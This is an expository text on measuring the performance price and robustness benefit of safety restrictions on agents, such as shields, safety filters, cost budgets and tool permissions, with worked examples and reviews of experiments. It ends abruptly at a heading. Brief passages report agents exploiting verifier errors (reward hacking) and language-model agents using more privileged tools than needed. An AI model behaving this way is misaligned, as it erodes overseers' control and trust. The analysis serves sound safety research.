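# Measuring the Cost and Benefit of Safety Restrictions on an Agent's Policies

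## What a restriction on policies can and cannot change

A safety restriction limits what an artificial agent may do. An agent is any system that repeatedly observes its situation and picks an action, such as a warehouse robot, the controller of a chemical plant, or a language model that calls software tools. Engineers restrict agents to prevent rare or expensive failures, but this usually reduces everyday performance because a rule that blocks harmful behaviour tends to block some useful behaviour too. To weigh the loss against the gain, they have to measure the loss under conditions they expect and the gain under conditions they don't expect. The theory of sequential decisions defines both.

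### Agents, models and returns

The usual mathematical description of an agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, a starting state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

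A policy is the agent's complete rule for acting. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) starts from the most general kind, which assigns a probability to each action based on everything the agent has seen and done so far. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. The policy class, Π, is the set of all policies the unrestricted agent could follow.

The return of a run is the sum of its rewards. Most of the literature discounts later rewards, multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1, so that even an endless task has a finite total. Chance affects every run, so one compares policies by their expected return:

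J(π) = E[r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + …]

This expectation depends on both the policy and the transition probabilities, which designers rarely know exactly. They work with a nominal model, the single description of the environment and reward that they treat as the expected case. Goerigk and Schöbel (2015) explain in *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* that this may be a measured value, the most likely forecast or an average environment, depending on the application. A policy's expected return under the nominal model is its nominal return, J_0(π).

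The nominal model can be wrong. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, give the example of a self-driving car whose mass lies somewhere between 950 and 1,050 kg. The mass affects how the car accelerates, but without further information nothing justifies treating one value in the range as likelier than another. In such cases designers write down an uncertainty set, a collection of alternative models against which they want protection, and compute the worst-case return:

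J_W(π) = the lowest expected return of π over all models in the uncertainty set

The same paper illustrates this with a small calculation. Suppose an action leads to a good state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and otherwise to a bad state with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The good state's lowest possible probability is 0.6, not 0.5, because the bad state's probability is at most 0.4 and the two must sum to one. J_W is the lowest *expected* return, so an unlucky single run can still do worse. It also depends on the set of models, since adding models can lower a policy's worst-case return but never raise it.

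### Four ways to restrict a policy class

A restriction allows only some of the policies in Π. Call the allowed ones the restricted class, Π_S.

Restrictions on policies commonly take four forms. A shield, or action filter, blocks an action that the agent proposes and substitutes an allowed one. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the policies that remain available as those that use allowed actions in every state. A cost budget attaches a separate cost to each step and admits only policies whose expected total cost stays within a limit, which *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) writes as {π ∈ Π : J_C(π) ≤ d}. A third form keeps the agent close to a reference policy, whose behaviour its designers already have some experience of. This closeness is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as one probability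 distribution departs from another. Tool permissions limit which programs a language-model agent may call and with what parameters. In *Progent* (2025), a system for controlling agents' privileges, a language model drafts these limits from the user's request.

The subset of policies that a mechanism allows is not always obvious. A cost budget limits a policy's average cost, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this does not guarantee a low cost in every run. Training often penalises distance from a reference policy instead of setting a hard limit, but the resulting policy is also optimal under some hard limit. If a policy maximises return minus a penalty proportional to its distance from the reference, then no policy at that distance or nearer has a higher return.

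Shields can also do more than forbid a fixed list of actions. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built one that tracks how much probability of a safety violation the policy is still allowed. At each step, the agent may use a randomised choice of action only if the expected remaining allowance, under the worst model in the uncertainty set, does not exceed the current one. They proved that this shield admits exactly the policies that meet the safety threshold, so a check on single steps can select the same policies as a constraint on whole policies.

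Tool-using agents often have the unrestricted policy class by default. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has the same access to every tool call, whether or not the task needs it.

### The subset inequality

Let F be any rule that assigns a number to each policy, and let Π_S be a subset of Π.

1. Every policy π in Π_S is also in Π, so F(π) is at most the maximum of F over Π.
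2. This holds for the best policy in Π_S too, so the maximum of F over Π_S is at most the maximum of F over Π.

(If no policy attains the maximum, the same argument works with the least upper bound.) The proof uses no property of F, so F could be the nominal return, the worst-case return, the average over the worst tenth of runs, or whatever the designers care about. A restriction therefore cannot raise the best achievable result by any one fixed measure. A safety mechanism can make the policy an agent ends up with more robust, but it cannot improve the robustness of the best policy available to the agent.

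In an example from Grand-Clément, a restriction lowers the best worst-case return. An agent presses one of two buttons. One leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, and either way the agent then returns to the start and presses again. Each button always leads to the same state, but the agent does not know which button is which, so the uncertainty set contains two models. Under the best stationary policy, the agent tosses a fair coin before every press, which guarantees a return of ½·γ/(1 − γ²). With memory, the agent can toss the coin once, see which state follows, and press the right button from then on, which guarantees γ·(½ + γ²/(1 − γ²)). At γ = 0.9 the two guarantees are about 2.37 and 4.29. A designer who wants simple and auditable behaviour might forbid memory, but here that would cut the best guarantee almost in half.

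So if designers could search all of Π for the highest J_W, a restriction would not help. It helps only if they select policies by one objective and judge them by another, or if training misses the optimum in the larger class. The first condition is common, and one reason is computational. Grand-Clément proves that, for general convex uncertainty sets, even deciding whether a given policy's worst-case return falls below a given number can be NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known and most experts doubt that one exists. Maximising return under a single model is far easier, and linear programming is enough for finite problems.

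*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) says that two models show a *value inversion* if one ranks policy π strictly above π′ while the other ranks π′ strictly above π. When the two objectives are both expected returns, a restriction that replaces π with π′ can raise the expected return under another model only if that model and the nominal model show a value inversion on these policies, or if the nominal model rates the two policies equally.

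Inversions are almost unavoidable. The paper proves that on any policy class containing an open set (roughly, a region within which every small adjustment to the action probabilities is also allowed), two models either rank all policies identically or rank some pair in opposite orders, leaving aside models under which every policy scores the same. Unless both returns increase in the same direction at every point, some small change to a policy raises one and lowers the other. The theorem also applies to the class of policies within a small margin of the nominal optimum, so restricting the agent to that class does not remove the problem. A restriction can, however, change which policy ranks highest.

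The theorem compares two single models, so it does not directly cover J_W, which is a minimum over many models. It also does not imply that the inversions are large. For rewards between 0 and 1, let δ be the largest total variation distance (which runs from 0 to 1) between the two models' next-state distributions. The paper shows that no pair of policies can have both gaps in return larger than ε as long as 1/(1 − γ) is below √(ε/δ). With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the highest possible return is 10, and the result rules out inversions above about 0.1, or 1% of the maximum. At γ = 0.99, the maximum is 100 and the bound rises to 10, or 10%. The actual inversions may be much smaller, since this version of the bound is loose. With an accurate model and a short horizon, a restriction that lowers the return by more than a trivial amount under one model can raise it by only a trivial amount under the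 other. Longer tasks leave more room for error, and therefore more room for a restriction to help.

### Price and benefit

Suppose designers select policies by nominal return. Let π_0 be the nominally best policy in Π and π_S the nominally best policy in Π_S. Then

price = J_0(π_0) − J_0(π_S)

benefit = J_W(π_S) − J_W(π_0)

The price is never negative, by the subset inequality with F = J_0. The benefit may be negative, because neither policy maximises J_W and either one may have the higher value of J_W.

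Definitions of the price vary. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues, 2025) uses essentially the definition above, the performance that a robust plant design loses in the nominal scenario. Goerigk and Schöbel report that the usual measure in robust optimization is the robust solution's worst-case value divided by the nominal optimum's nominal value. They call this "a rather pessimistic view", since it counts only the extra costs of the robust solution and ignores what that solution may save when conditions are not nominal. The nominal-minus-nominal price separates the extra costs from these savings, which are counted in the benefit.

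Here is an example with three policies and two models, one nominal and one off-nominal. The uncertainty set contains both.

| Policy | Nominal return | Off-nominal return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −400 | −400 |
| B | 94 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Without a restriction, the designers pick A. If a safety mechanism removes A, they pick B, which lowers the nominal return by 100 − 94 = 6 and raises the off-nominal return by 60 − (−400) = 460. The best worst-case return in the class is still 70, from C. Removing A makes no better policy available. It only stops a selection rule that ignores the off-nominal model from choosing the policy that performs worst under that model. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on whether the probability of off-nominal conditions exceeds the break-even point.

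Other restrictions on the same three policies give quite different results:

| Policies allowed | Policy chosen | Price | Benefit | Best worst-case return allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| B, C | B | 6 | 460 | 70 |
| C | C | 30 | 470 | 70 |
| A, C | A | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| A, B | A | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Removing B as well as A raises the price by another 24 and the benefit by only another 10, so most of the protection comes from the first ban. In the last row, removing C has a price and a benefit of zero because nobody was going to choose C, but it removes the policy with the highest worst-case return in the class. If the designers later switch to selecting by worst-case return, the most they can get is 60. Price and benefit depend on the selection rule as well as the restriction, so both have to be measured again when the rule changes.

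A restriction can also be partial. If a limit allows A in at most one run in a hundred, the designers mix A and B, and the expected value is 94.06 under the nominal model and 55.4 under the other. Compared with a full ban on A, the loss under the nominal model falls from 6 to 5.94, and the benefit under the other model falls from 460 to 455.4.

The loss from a ban depends on the best policy that remains, so it cannot be judged from the banned action alone. Removing A causes a loss of 6 because B is still available; without B, the loss would be 30. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026) describes the same effect in planning humanitarian aid deliveries. Spreading traffic away from the shortest corridor delays deliveries only slightly if the network has parallel routes, but greatly if the only alternative is one long detour.

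### When the benefit is negative

If A in the example returned 80 off-nominal instead of −400, the cost of removing A would still be 6, but the worst-case return would fall from 80 to 60, so the benefit would be −20. The restriction would make things worse under both models. A rule that forbids a vehicle from ever crossing a solid line could have this effect if it also prevented the vehicle from swerving around an obstacle.

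The restriction itself can contain errors, which is another reason not to assume that its benefit is positive. A shield enforces safety only "within the assumed model" (*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, 2026). In experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, an existing kind of shield that relies on a single estimate of the transition probabilities could allow safety violations, which is why they built theirs on an uncertainty set. Keeping a policy close to a reference policy has a similar weakness. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies models trained against an automatic checker that makes mistakes. It shows that staying close to the reference limits how much the probability of exploiting those mistakes can change, so that probability is small only if it was already small under the reference.

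### Ties

A restriction can improve an agent's off-nominal performance without lowering its nominal return. This happens if several policies share the best nominal return but differ off-nominal, and the restriction removes the ones that perform badly off-nominal.

In the two-button example, let the nominal model be the wiring in which the left button is the good one. One policy always presses left. Another presses left until that leads to the bad state, then presses right from then on. The bad state never appears under the nominal model, so the policies behave identically and both return about 4.74 at γ = 0.9. Under the other wiring, the policy that always presses left returns 0 and the one that switches returns about 3.84. A rule against repeating an action that has just failed would remove the policy that always presses left. This would not lower the best return under the nominal model,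 and it could raise the return under the other wiring by up to 3.84. The rule against memory also leaves the best nominal return unchanged, but it removes the policy that switches.

The phrase "up to" is needed because, with ties, π_0 is not a single policy, and the measured benefit depends on which of the tied policies the search returned. If the search had found the switching policy without the first rule, that rule would have gained nothing. A benefit figure therefore needs a stated tie-breaking rule or a range.

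Exact ties may be rare outside small examples, but near-ties are almost as useful. Goerigk and Schöbel describe light robustness, a method that first fixes how far the nominal result may fall short of the best and then looks for the most reliable solution within that margin. With a margin of zero, the method only breaks ties. *A solution robustness approach applied to network optimization problems* (2021) tested a related method that looks for a plan needing few changes if conditions shift, using margins of 0%, 1%, 2% and 5%. Accepting a nominal cost slightly above the optimum significantly reduced the changes needed later.

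Language-model agents may offer a practical case. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that, across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a more privileged tool in over 30% of cases when a less privileged one would have sufficed. If the reward counts only whether the agent finished the task, both tools earn the same reward, and removing the more privileged one should not lower the return. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), the study behind those figures, proposes training agents to tolerate temporary tool failures and retry at the same privilege level before trying a stronger tool. Retries take time, so if the nominal return counts time, the restriction does lower it, though probably only slightly.

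## Choosing the baseline and dividing the measured loss

The price of a restriction compares the nominally best policy in Π with the nominally best policy in Π_S. Experiments instead compare trained agents, which are often suboptimal, so a difference in their returns reflects both the restriction and the training. The size and even the sign of that difference can depend on which unrestricted policy is used as the baseline.

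### Three baselines and the parts of the loss

An evaluator can compare a restricted agent with the unrestricted optimum, the best safe policy, or an unrestricted agent trained with the same learning algorithm, amount of experience, computing time and tuning effort. The best safe policy has the highest nominal return among all policies that meet the safety requirement (for example, "never hit a wall"), whichever mechanism enforces it.

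Here is an invented example:

| Policy | Nominal return |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted optimum | 100 |
| Best safe policy | 94 |
| Best policy the architecture allows | 88 |
| Trained restricted agent | 85 |
| Trained unrestricted agent | 83 |

The trained restricted agent returns 15 less than the unrestricted optimum. The safety requirement accounts for 100 − 94 = 6, which no mechanism that enforces the requirement could recover. The architecture accounts for another 94 − 88 = 6, because it also blocks some safe policies. Training accounts for the last 88 − 85 = 3, because the architecture allows a better policy than the one the agent found. The loss from the restriction is 100 − 88 = 12, which includes the losses from the requirement and the architecture but not from training.

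An experimenter who only trains the two agents sees 85 against 83, so the restriction looks like a gain of 2. The unrestricted agent has a training shortfall too, and a much larger one, 100 − 83 = 17. In general,

measured loss = price + restricted agent's shortfall − unrestricted agent's shortfall

which here is 12 + 3 − 17 = −2. For a team that must deploy one of these two agents next week, the restriction really does raise the return by 2. For a team that expects to train much longer, the 12 matters more. If longer training brought the restricted agent to 87 and the unrestricted agent to 97, the measured loss would be 10, with exactly the same restriction.

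Sampling error aside, a negative measured loss means that the unrestricted baseline agent fell short of its optimum. By the subset inequality, the unrestricted optimum is at least as good as any restricted policy. If the restricted agent returns 85 and the unrestricted agent returns 83, the unrestricted agent is at least 2 below its optimum.

The returns of trained agents cannot determine the gap between the unrestricted and restricted optima, because each return only shows that the corresponding optimum is at least that high. An upper limit on the gap requires an upper limit on the unrestricted optimum. If the largest possible reward per step implies that no policy can return more than 110, and the restricted agent returns 85, the gap is at most 110 − 85 = 25. For a small finite model, one can compute the optima directly and doesn't need this bound.

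The split assumes that the architecture allows only safe policies. Suppose a filter misses a hazard, and the best policy it allows returns 97. The architecture's part of the loss would then be 94 − 97 = −3. The negative value means that the filter allows a policy that breaks the requirement, so it should not be read as a saving. The split also depends on how designers define "safe". If they define it as "whatever our filter permits", the architecture's part is zero by definition and the requirement accounts for all 12. They should therefore write down the requirement before they build the architecture.

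### A filter that blocks only unsafe actions

The architecture's part of the loss can be zero. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this in six steps for a filter that blocks no more than safety requires.

1. Designers mark a failure set, which contains the states that the agent must never enter. For a car, these might be the states in which it touches a wall.
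2. Some states outside the failure set are already lost. A car heading for a wall too fast to brake has not crashed yet, but it will. Leaving out all such states gives the largest safe set, the largest collection of states in which the agent can remain forever if it acts correctly.
3. In any state of this set, an action is safe if every next state it could lead to is also in the set. The policies that use only safe actions are exactly the (stationary) policies that avoid failure with probability 1 from every starting state in the set.
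4. A perfect filter, also known as a least-restrictive filter, leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. Write φ(s, a) for the action that the filter executes when the agent proposes a in state s.
5. Now treat the filter as part of the environment. The agent may propose anything, but the reward and the next state depend on φ(s, a). This filtered process is an ordinary MDP, so standard learning algorithms apply to it.
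6. The optimal value V of the filtered process satisfies

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ·E[V(next state)] }

As a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe ones. The equation is therefore the same as the one for the best safe policy, which takes the maximum over safe actions only. When γ is below 1, this equation has only one bounded solution, so the two optimal values are equal.

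Therefore, if a policy comes within ε of the optimum in the filtered process, running it through the same filter gives a safe policy within ε of the best safe one. The filter has to stay in place after training because the agent may have learned to propose unsafe actions. During training, the filter always replaced those actions, so proposing them had no bad consequences.

Oh and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and performance is "not inherent". This is true when the baseline is the best safe policy. In the example above, a perfect filter would raise the best allowed return from 88 to 94, which would reduce the loss from 12 to 6. The agent could earn the remaining 6 only by breaking the safety requirement.

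That remainder may be large, because the theorem's safety requirement allows no risk of failure. Suppose a shortcut is worth 10 and has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, while a detour is worth 9 and has none. The perfect filter blocks the shortcut, just as it would block one that failed half the time, which results in a loss of 1. If every action in every state carries some risk, however slight, the largest safe set is empty and the theorem does not apply.

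The theorem also assumes that a perfect filter exists and that designers can build it. According to Oh and colleagues, dynamic programming, the standard way to compute one, does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions. In their experiments, the robot's observations had 40 dimensions in one task and 72 in the other, so they had to use approximate filters.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiment

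Those experiments used Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks for testing safe learning. The robot was a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, it had to reach a fixed target without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive as fast as possible along a circle inside a square wall.

Oh and colleagues tested two filters. A value-based filter switched to a learned fallback policy when a neural network's estimate of the car's safety was too low. A rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the simulated car reached a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. They trained the driving policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The baselines were SAC without a filter and constrained policy optimization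 (CPO), an algorithm that maximises return subject to a limit on expected cost. They ran each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

The car never violated the safety rules in either task with the rollout-based filter, and it had some violations with the value-based filter, but fewer than with either baseline. The filtered agents also matched or exceeded the baselines' returns. On Goal, CPO's return was far lower at the common training budget but caught up when the researchers trained it to convergence. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter had a significantly higher return than unfiltered SAC, and CPO remained below it even after convergence.

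These results support the claim that a good filter need not lower the return an agent reaches in practice. They do not measure how much return is lost relative to the unrestricted optimum, because the SAC baseline's episodes ended as soon as the car violated a safety rule. The agent then lost all the reward it could have earned afterwards, and Oh and colleagues point out that this encourages it to learn safe behaviour. Since the baseline was also learning to be safe, we can infer little from the comparison about how much an agent indifferent to walls and pillars could earn.

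The filtered agent's higher return on Circle must come from training, since the unfiltered agent can execute any policy the filtered one can. Oh and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Circle rewards driving fast near the walls, so much of an unfiltered agent's experience consists of crashes, while the filter concentrates experience on useful driving. On Goal, the shortest route often avoids the obstacles anyway, and the filter sped up learning much less.

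The experiment also gave the filters more resources. Oh and colleagues trained every method on the driving task for the same number of steps, but they had separately trained the safety policy behind the filters for two million steps, at least 13 times as many. A fair comparison on a single task would count those extra steps. They matter less over many tasks, because designers can reuse a filter for any task with the same dynamics and failure set. The researchers also tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the best return and fewest violations, and CPO's neural network had 64 units per layer where the others had 256. None of this affects the theorem, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence that filtering doesn't reduce performance.

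### Shields that allow a small risk

If zero risk is unattainable or would require giving up too much, designers can require that the probability of failure stay below some threshold p. A shield for this requirement should not ban every risky action, because a policy may be able to take some risk and still meet the requirement. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a small example with a limit of 0.5 on expected cost. The best safe policy picks each of two actions half the time and earns an expected reward of 0.5 at an expected cost of exactly 0.5. A classic shield would block one of these actions. If that action has a reward and cost of 1, and the other has a reward and cost of 0, the shield loses the whole expected reward of 0.5. All of this loss is due to the architecture, since the requirement permits the better policy.

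Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this loss with the kind of risk allowance described earlier for robust shields. The allowance starts at p, and at each step the agent assigns a new one to every possible next state, as long as the expected allowance does not rise. Each state must get at least the smallest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from there, which the researchers compute beforehand. For example, with an allowance of 1% and two equally likely next states, the agent can assign 2% to one and 0% to the other if the second can be made perfectly safe.

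They prove that the best policy under this shield is also the best of all policies that meet the threshold, including policies with memory. The architecture's part of the loss is therefore zero when the lowest achievable risks are exact. In practice the method uses slight overestimates of these risks, which make the shield somewhat too strict. The resulting loss disappears as the estimates improve, as long as some policy is strictly safer than the threshold requires. The method also requires a known model of the dynamics that matter for safety.

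Their experiments show that a shield can slow learning without much effect on the final return. In two grid worlds, an agent had to reach a far bank without falling into lava. Its moves went in a random direction 4% of the time, and the shield limited the probability of falling in to 1%. An unshielded agent trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common learning algorithm, almost immediately learned to go straight up, which was too risky. The shielded agent had to find a bridge or a way round the lava. Its final return was close to the maximum of 1, but it took significantly longer to reach that level.

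The final loss is small partly because the agent earns 1 for reaching the far bank, however late it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.99, a route that took 20 extra steps would earn about 18% less, and the same shield would cause a noticeable loss.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall also tested CPO and a version of PPO that adds a penalty for unsafe behaviour. Both seemed to learn the safety constraint, but neither achieved a good return in all of the tasks. The researchers suggest that these algorithms converge slowly when the constraint is very restrictive. If they are right, much of the measured gap between the methods comes from incomplete training, and an evaluator who attributed the gap to the safety constraint would overstate how much return is lost to it.

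### When many actions have the same effect

A filter can itself cause part of the training shortfall, for example when it replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analyse a problem they call action aliasing, in which the filter maps many unsafe actions to the same safe action, so they all lead to the same reward and next state.

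This is a problem for algorithms that learn with two neural networks, an actor that proposes actions and a critic that estimates the return from each action. The actor improves by shifting its proposals in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Suppose the safe actions are the numbers from −1 to 1, the best action is 0.4, and the actor proposes 3. The filter executes 1, as it would if the actor proposed 2.9 or 3.1, so an accurate critic assigns all three proposals the same value. The actor gets no signal to move in either direction, and the filter keeps executing 1 although 0.4 would be better.

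Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of building in the filter. One treats it as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do. The other makes it the last step of the policy, so that the learning algorithm can calculate how changing the proposed action affects the executed one. They prove that the optimal value is the same in both cases. Any difference in return between the two must then come from training, so the comparison isolates the training shortfall.

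They tested both versions on balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor drone, steering around obstacles, and managing a building's energy use. With the learning algorithm A2C, which samples actions from a learned distribution, the two versions produced the same policies, as their theory predicts. With TD3, which learns a fixed action for each state, treating the filter as part of the environment gave clearly better returns on every task except the pendulum, where the two versions were about equal. Several runs with the filter inside the policy never converged.

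A filter inside the policy always removes the learning signal in the blocked direction. With the filter in the environment, the signal disappears completely only if the critic is perfect. Real critics make errors, which can leave enough gradient for the actor to escape.

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. In the numerical example, this pushes the proposal from 3 back towards 1, and once it is inside the safe range, the ordinary learning signal can take it to 0.4. In principle, the penalty does not lower the best achievable return, because an agent can avoid it by proposing the safe action directly. But an agent that adds random noise to its actions cannot fully avoid the penalty near the edge of the safe range. This might be why the remedies slightly lowered A2C's return on the obstacle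 task, where the best route runs close to unsafe regions. They raised A2C's return on the other three tasks. For TD3 with the filter inside the policy, remedies based on the same distance helped on all four tasks.

The strength of the penalty affects performance, and on the pendulum a strong penalty could lower it significantly. Markgraf and colleagues tried four settings and mainly report the best one for each case, so a designer who had to choose in advance might do worse. The improved versions with the filter inside the policy also took 3 to 12 times as long to train as those with the filter in the environment. If the versions were compared at equal computing time rather than equal experience, the advantage of those with the filter inside the policy could shrink or vanish.

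Action aliasing is consistent with the filtering theorem, which assumes a learning algorithm that converges with sufficient exploration. Practical algorithms for continuous actions rarely come with such a guarantee, so an agent can perform much worse than the best safe policy even when its filter has no architecture loss.

### The return lost while learning

The comparison so far has been between final policies. An agent that learns while acting also loses reward during learning, and restricting how it explores can increase or reduce this loss. The simplest setting for studying this loss is a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. The agent's regret is the total expected reward it would have earned by always choosing the best arm, minus the total expected reward of the arms it chose.

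Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new designs for its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any time. Let μ_0 be the average reward of the default arm (the current website) and α the fraction the company is willing to lose. The rule is that after every round t,

total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α)·μ_0·t

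The agent's budget is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. Each round with the default arm adds α·μ_0 to the budget. If μ_0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a default round adds 0.05, while a round with an arm that gives no reward uses up 0.45. If the only known fact about a new arm is that its reward cannot be negative, the agent has to play the default nine times before it can try the new arm once.

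The best arm always satisfies this rule, since it earns at least as much as the default. An agent that already knew the best arm would lose nothing, so the restriction causes no long-run loss. All the loss comes from slower learning, so conservative bandits are convenient for studying that loss on its own.

One simple algorithm plays only the default until the budget can cover all the losses an ordinary learning algorithm might incur, then runs that algorithm without restriction. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the worst-case regret by about 1/(α·μ_0), which is 20 for the numbers above.

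Their own algorithm, Conservative UCB, keeps a range of plausible average rewards for each arm, based on the data so far. In each round it selects the arm with the highest upper limit, because that arm might be the best, and checks whether the budget would remain non-negative even if every arm's true reward were at the lower limit of its range. If so, it plays that arm, and otherwise it plays the default. The extra regret is now an added term rather than a multiple, and Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid such a term in the worst case. The same lower bound applies even if the company only cares about its total revenue at the end, so in the worst case protecting revenue throughout adds essentially no regret beyond what protecting the final total requires.

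Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extend the idea to problems in which each action has a list of known features and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. Their algorithm also falls back on a baseline policy whenever the promising action might break the rule. They split its regret after T rounds into two terms:

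regret ≤ (ordinary regret in the rounds spent learning) + n_T·Δ

Here n_T is the number of rounds in which the algorithm fell back on the baseline, and Δ is the largest gap in expected reward between the best action and the baseline's action. The bound on ordinary regret grows like √T, up to a logarithmic factor. The term for caution stays below a constant however long the algorithm runs, because after enough learning it no longer needs the baseline.

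The average loss per round therefore depends heavily on how long the agent runs. If an agent falls back 2,000 times and loses 0.1 each time, the total loss from caution is 200. That is 0.05 per round over 4,000 rounds but 0.005 over 40,000. The constant rises as α falls. If the baseline may be nearly optimal, halving α roughly quadruples the bound on the number of cautious rounds, though each such round then loses little.

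Kazerouni and colleagues simulated 100 actions with four features each and a baseline as good as the tenth-best action. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds each. At first, the cautious algorithm had much lower regret per round than the ordinary one, which was trying some very poor actions. The cautious algorithm's regret per round then stayed flat while it built up its budget, and later approached the ordinary algorithm's. An evaluator would therefore report that caution improves performance if the experiment stopped after the first few rounds, could report a substantial loss if it stopped somewhat later, and would find almost no difference if it ran long enough. The ordinary algorithm broke the revenue rule in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, particularly when α was small, while the cautious algorithm never did.

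Some of the caution may be unnecessary even under the same rule. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports that these algorithms often play the baseline for a very long time before they explore, partly because their lower limits on the rewards may be too pessimistic. It includes, as a benchmark, an idealised version that checks the rule using the true average rewards. Like the architecture's part of the loss, the gap between this version and the practical algorithm is return that the rule would have allowed the agent to earn.

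The rule's protection also depends on whether it applies to expected rewards or to the rewards the agent receives. Wu and colleagues and Kazerouni and colleagues mainly apply it to expected rewards, so a run of bad luck can still push actual revenue below the limit. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to received rewards, which suits a company that has to pay its bills from them.

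### A limit on every single round

A limit on the total lets an agent make one very bad choice if its earlier rounds went well enough. With the numbers above, an agent could follow nine ordinary rounds with one worth nothing and still meet the limit. This may be acceptable for website revenue, but in a clinical trial it would let good results for nine patients justify a useless treatment for the tenth.

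*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) therefore requires the expected reward in every round to stay above a threshold, with high probability. If the threshold is (1 − α) times the baseline's reward, any agent that meets it in every round also meets the limit on the total, but an agent can meet the limit on the total and still fall below the threshold in some rounds. In the example, the per-round rule allows only actions worth at least 0.45.

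This changes how the agent can explore. If the arms were separate and the agent knew nothing about them, it could never try a new one. Khezeli and Bitar assume a continuous range of actions, such as mixtures of several drugs. The agent can then make random changes to the baseline mixture that are small enough to keep even the worst plausible result above the threshold. From the results, it learns which larger changes are safe, so the set of actions it can use expands.

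The stricter rule does not worsen the long-run growth of the regret bounds. Khezeli and Bitar prove a bound on expected regret proportional to √T·log T, which is close to the best possible even without a safety rule. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) proves a similar bound and shows that its main algorithm falls back on cautious actions at most about log T times, compared with about √T times in Khezeli and Bitar's analysis. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14, though both bounds also contain constants that can be large.

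These results depend on the best action being safe, which is always true under a rule that compares rewards with the baseline's. Moradipari and colleagues also consider a rule that sets an upper limit on the reward in each round, under which the best action may be unsafe. If it is, the restriction causes a lasting loss as well as a temporary one. Recent work such as *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) still uses the per-round baseline rule, under which the only loss comes from learning.

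## Computing the price of robustness in a single decision

If a problem is small enough to solve exactly, one can compute how much a restriction worsens the best achievable result, without error from imperfect training. Robust optimization, the study of decisions that must work despite uncertain data, developed this calculation first for linear programmes. In these programmes, the decision-maker chooses every quantity before learning the true data, so a policy is a list of numbers.

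### A linear programme with uncertain coefficients

A linear programme asks for non-negative quantities x_1, …, x_n that

maximise c_1·x_1 + … + c_n·x_n

subject to a_1·x_1 + … + a_n·x_n ≤ b

usually with many such constraints. In a factory, x_j could be the output of product j, c_j its profit per unit, a_j the machine hours each unit takes, and b the hours available. Suppose the factory knows each a_j only to within ±â_j. The best nominal plan typically uses every available hour, so even a small error in the wrong direction makes the plan impossible to carry out.

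Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, give an example from PILOT4, a test problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. One constraint requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.4. Most of its weights are numbers like 8.598819, which probably describe a technical process and are unlikely to be accurate to seven digits. If these weights can be wrong by 0.1%, the sum at the nominal optimum can fall short by 104.9, or about 450% of the requirement. With random errors of that size, the optimum violates the constraint half the time, and the shortfall exceeds 150% of the requirement in 18% of cases. The sum is this sensitive because its large terms almost cancel. The largest uncertain term is about 53,700, so a 0.1% error in its weight changes the sum by more than twice the requirement.

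### Full protection

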